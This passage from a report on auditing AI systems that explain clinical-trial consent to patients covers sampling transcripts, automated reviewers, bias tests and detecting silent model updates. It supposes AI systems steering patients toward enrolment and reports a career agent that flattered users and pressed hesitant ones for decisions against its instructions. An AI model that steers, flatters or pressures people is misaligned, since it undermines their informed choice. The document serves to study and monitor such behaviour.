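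In the 1% example, the reviewer also misses ten conversations among the 9,415 it did not flag. A random sample of 300 of those 9,415 would probably contain none of the ten. To learn what share the reviewer misses, a hospital could tell a version of the system to encourage enrolment, as in the paired-instruction test, secretly mix the resulting conversations in with the others, and count how many the reviewer catches.

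The self-flagging that Allen and colleagues propose could find people who need help, but it is badly suited to detecting steering, because a patient whom the system has talked into a trial may not sound confused or hesitant. The reviewer therefore has to examine what the system wrote as well as how the patient reacted.

### An audit of 17,930 messages

The fullest audit so far comes from career advice. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that helped young adults think about their careers over four days. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers analysed every message in its conversations with 185 people and compared its behaviour with its written instructions.

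The agent mostly kept to numerical limits. In the larger of the two studies, 72% of its replies stayed within two sentences, as instructed. It was much worse at following instructions about manner. Its developers had told it not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages. They had also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its messages, and more than half the participants were never challenged. A reader of any one conversation would not have noticed the problem, because a friendly reply without a challenge looks normal.

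"Be neutral about the trial" is also an instruction about manner, so a hospital should not assume that its system follows it. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing rules that an auditor can check in a transcript. A consent system's instructions could require it to mention a risk whenever it mentions a benefit, and forbid it to praise the patient in a message that asks for her decision. The career agent praised the user in 45% of its requests for a decision. A system may still break rules that are easy to check. In the smaller study, the agent asked several questions at once in 39% of its messages, although its instructions allowed only one at a time.

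When people avoided choosing, the agent almost always asked again, and the commitments it then got were the weakest in the study. People who were asked to decide more often ended up with more doubt about their plans, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The requests may not have caused the doubt, because hesitant people naturally received more of them. But an auditor can easily count how often a consent system asks again after a patient hesitates, and there is little reason to let the system do this.

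LLMs did most of the coding, and the researchers sensibly checked them against people first. Two people independently coded 200 messages, and the researchers used a model for a category only if it agreed with the human answers nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other. A mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve categories. A more capable model qualified for one of the other two, whether the agent had challenged the participant, but the two people had agreed poorly on that category themselves. The test was also easier than it seems, because for most categories the researchers scored the models only on messages where both people had given the same answer, which excluded the borderline messages that are most likely to matter in consent.

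### Steering that no single transcript shows

Suppose the platform shows all the knee patients considering the trial, at the start, that the new drug prevents some clots but causes more bleeding. When patients then ask whether the drug works, 80% of the system's replies in English mention the bleeding again alongside the lower rate of clots, compared with 70% of its replies in Spanish. Someone reading a single reply would find nothing wrong with it, because the patient has already seen the bleeding figure. Finding the difference requires counting how many replies in each language mention the bleeding.

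By the usual sample-size formula, an auditor needs about 290 conversations in each language for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. If one patient in twenty speaks Spanish, a random sample of 300 conversations would include only about 15 in Spanish. The auditor would therefore have to score every Spanish conversation and a similar number in English, probably with software.

The same method works for age or wealth, although a hospital may have to use postcode or insurance as a rough guide to wealth. The auditor should choose a few comparisons in advance, because checking 20 features of the conversations across three kinds of group means running 60 tests, and about three will look significant by chance.

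Patients in different groups also ask different questions, which could explain a gap. To rule this out, the auditor can take the patient's messages from a logged conversation, change one detail, such as her age, and run both versions through the same model several times. Researchers have tried this kind of test on medical questions, with mixed results:

- Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put four questions about giving up smoking to six LLMs on behalf of twelve invented users. Every model mentioned prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. In five of the six, a user who claimed healthcare expertise got fewer facts than one who claimed none.
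- Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms. The models picked up cues to identity from the users' writing, so a consent system could tailor its answers even if the hospital never tells it who the patient is.
- *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four open-weight models on six written cases and found no difference by race or sex that survived correction for multiple tests. The one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name.

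The pain study suggests that auditors should use several names for each group and measure how much the answers vary when nothing about the patient changes. It also suggests that they should report the smallest difference their audit could have detected and audit each version of the system separately. Auditors should avoid a weakness of the smoking study, whose invented users differed in several ways at once, so the gaps it found can't be attributed to age or expertise alone.

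Some differences are legitimate. A medicine approved for adults isn't always suitable for teenagers, which may justify part of the gap for them, and an older knee patient may need to hear more about bleeding. Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor" of core facts that everyone should get where relevant, while tone and vocabulary can vary. Auditors could treat any gap in those facts as a fault and look into the other differences case by case.

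Comparing groups won't reveal a slant that affects everyone equally. To detect one, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as the approved script or scores from the tests the hospital ran before launch.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most hospitals would probably use an LLM hosted by a company, which can change the model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored such services by repeatedly sending them the same short requests and found 37 suspected changes across 29 model services and seven providers. When the researchers asked about some of these changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

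A hospital can check for itself whether the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It searches for prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which word is more likely. Sending those prompts regularly and comparing the replies reveals a change at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method of this kind. The method can't show whether the change matters to patients, so the hospital would still have to repeat its tests.

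Running a fixed copy of an open model on the hospital's own computers avoids most of this problem. Allen and colleagues recommend an institutional LLM on a closed network, mainly for privacy, but this setup would also let the hospital decide when to update the model. The hospital should also monitor the automated reviewer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLMs that grade other AI output, recommends version tracking and periodic re-validation of the graders. If the reviewer changes, flags may fall suddenly only because the new version misses problems the old one would have flagged.

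### When to pause the system

Before the first patient uses the system, a committee should set rules for when to pause it, because stopping will be harder once a clinic depends on it. Some findings justify stopping at once, such as a confirmed case in which the system told a patient that her doctor would choose her drug in a randomised trial. An unexplained change of model also justifies stopping until the hospital has tested the new version.

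For subtler steering, the committee needs a threshold, such as pausing the system after two confirmed cases in a random sample of 300 conversations. If the system steers people in 2% of conversations, this rule will trigger a pause 98% of the time. At 1%, it will do so 80% of the time, and at 0.1%, about 4% of the time. A rise in withdrawals is worth investigating but shouldn't trigger a pause automatically, since people also leave trials because of side effects.

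A pause protects only future patients, so someone also has to contact those who have already decided. A trial participant who hears a corrected explanation can still withdraw, but a surgical patient needs to hear it before the operation. A person should therefore read flagged conversations within days, even if the random sample waits until the end of the quarter. The hospital also needs enough trained staff to take over the conversations. If it has cut those posts to save money, pausing the system will be very hard.

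### Keeping patients' conversations private

Removing names does not make a transcript anonymous. Nepal and colleagues scanned their messages and found no direct identifiers, but the text still contained clues such as schools, employers and the first names of relatives. They published only paraphrases and kept the original transcripts within the team, but they sent de-identified text to outside models for coding. The model providers' terms allowed the companies to keep that data for up to about 30 days. Consent conversations are more sensitive, since a patient may mention an abortion or a violent partner, so a hospital would have good reason to run the automated reviewer on its own computers.

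An audit that leaves out people who declined a study would miss any conversations that frightened people away, yet those who declined have refused to take part in research. The hospital could ask everyone's permission before the chat begins, explain who may read the transcript, and offer those who object a conversation with a person. It should also set a date for deleting the transcripts and log everyone who opens one, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for exported records.

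### What recordings of human consent have shown

In November 2013, India's drug regulator ordered researchers to video-record the consent process for every participant in a clinical trial. In July 2015, India narrowed the rule to trials of new chemical entities in vulnerable groups, and required only audio recording for patients with HIV or leprosy.

An ethics committee at KEM Hospital in Mumbai reviewed these recordings much as a committee might review an AI's transcripts. *A Retrospective Study of Ethics Committee Monitoring Checklists* (Shetty, Tripathi and colleagues, 2023) describes the committee's review of 85 recordings from seven company-sponsored trials, covering between a quarter and half of the participants in each trial. The staff knew they were being recorded, but required information was missing from 49 of the 85 recordings, and in 44% nobody checked whether the participant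 had understood. Four participants read the document and signed it without talking to the investigator.

The sound was unclear in 22 recordings, and the picture was upside down in 15. Other people were sometimes in the room, and the committee judged that 19 recordings failed to protect privacy. Text logs would at least avoid the problems with sound and picture.

The Mumbai checklist mostly checked for missing information. *Conveying Equipoise* comes closer to an audit for steering. It analysed 105 recorded appointments in which 23 British doctors offered patients a place in a trial. All the doctors said in interviews that they meant to present the treatments neutrally, but in 48 appointments (46%) they omitted or undermined the uncertainty about which treatment was better. Some recommended a treatment when the patient seemed unsure, and others described the options unevenly or shared a hunch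 about the trial's result.

The slant did not necessarily favour enrolment, since 83 of the 105 patients declined to join. The trials also came from a group that had trouble recruiting or was likely to, so 46% may be higher than usual. Still, a consent system that steered patients in 1% of conversations by the same standard would be far more neutral than these doctors. Auditors should score some human conversations with the same checklist. Otherwise, a committee may shut down a system that does better than the staff who would replace it.

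Researchers mostly use recordings to train recruiters. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a conservative treatment pathway*, the protocol of a British trial on appendicitis in children, calls for researchers to review recorded consultations during the pilot phase and coach staff at every site.

### Does the audit use up the time saved?

Reading every conversation could cancel the time saved, but auditors can avoid this by reading a sample. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 transcripts whether the system holds 5,000 conversations or 50,000, so auditors need to read a smaller share of conversations as the system grows.

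If a system saved staff 19.3 minutes per patient, as PEAR did, it would save them about 3,200 hours over 10,000 patients. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading every conversation would take 2,500 hours, which is most of the time saved. Reading 300 random transcripts and the 585 flagged ones would take about 220 hours, or 7% of the time saved. If two people each spent 45 minutes scoring each of those 885 transcripts, roughly as long as the PIC raters took, the audit would take about 1,330 hours, or 41% of the time saved.

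A small trial gains much less from the system once auditing is counted. With 200 participants, the system saves 64 hours, but reading every transcript once takes 50. Even if none of the 200 transcripts showed steering, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Small trials would do better to share a system and an audit.

### What anyone has tried or required

Rudra and colleagues propose five safeguards in their study of ChatGPT-5's consent texts, according to SciBiome. The table lists these alongside the three proposals from Allen and colleagues, and gives the closest attempt at each.

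| Proposal | Closest attempt |
| --- | --- |
| **Allen and colleagues** | |
| People read a random sample of conversations | The Mumbai committee reviewed a share of human consent recordings |
| The LLM writes a report on each conversation | None for consent |
| The LLM flags conversations that need attention | Nepal and colleagues used separate models to code a career agent's messages |
| **Rudra and colleagues** | |
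| Neutrality is the default | Their own neutral text for one trial, with no participants |
| Formal control of prompts, with no recruitment-oriented framing | Some universities require approval before researchers change how they use AI |
| Independent scrutiny of how developers tune the model | None for consent |
| Ethics committees document prompts, outputs and safeguards | Ojewale and colleagues' logging program, as a demonstration |
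| An explicit map of which interventions are permissible | None for consent |

University ethics committees have started to ask about AI, but none of the policies below requires anyone to read transcripts. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* comes closest. The university's application form has included questions about AI since May 2026. Researchers should describe how they will monitor the AI's performance, including model drift. The committee must approve changes in AI use beforehand, but researchers can't seek approval for changes they don't know about.

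San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* also requires a monitoring plan. The University of Pennsylvania's *Responsibilities of Researchers Using AI Technology* (2026) tells researchers to keep checking that the model works as intended. Northeastern University's *AI Systems Used in Human Subjects Research* (2025) introduces a form that collects details when researchers first apply, but it doesn't change what the committee expects of them. The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's *IRB tipsheet AI in human subjects research* is unusual in mentioning consent directly, and one of its examples is an AI tool that gives participants informed consent information.

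A committee that already demands a monitoring plan could require this kind of audit without waiting for a new regulation. It would only have to reject plans that don't specify how many conversations people will read, who will read them and what result would stop the system.
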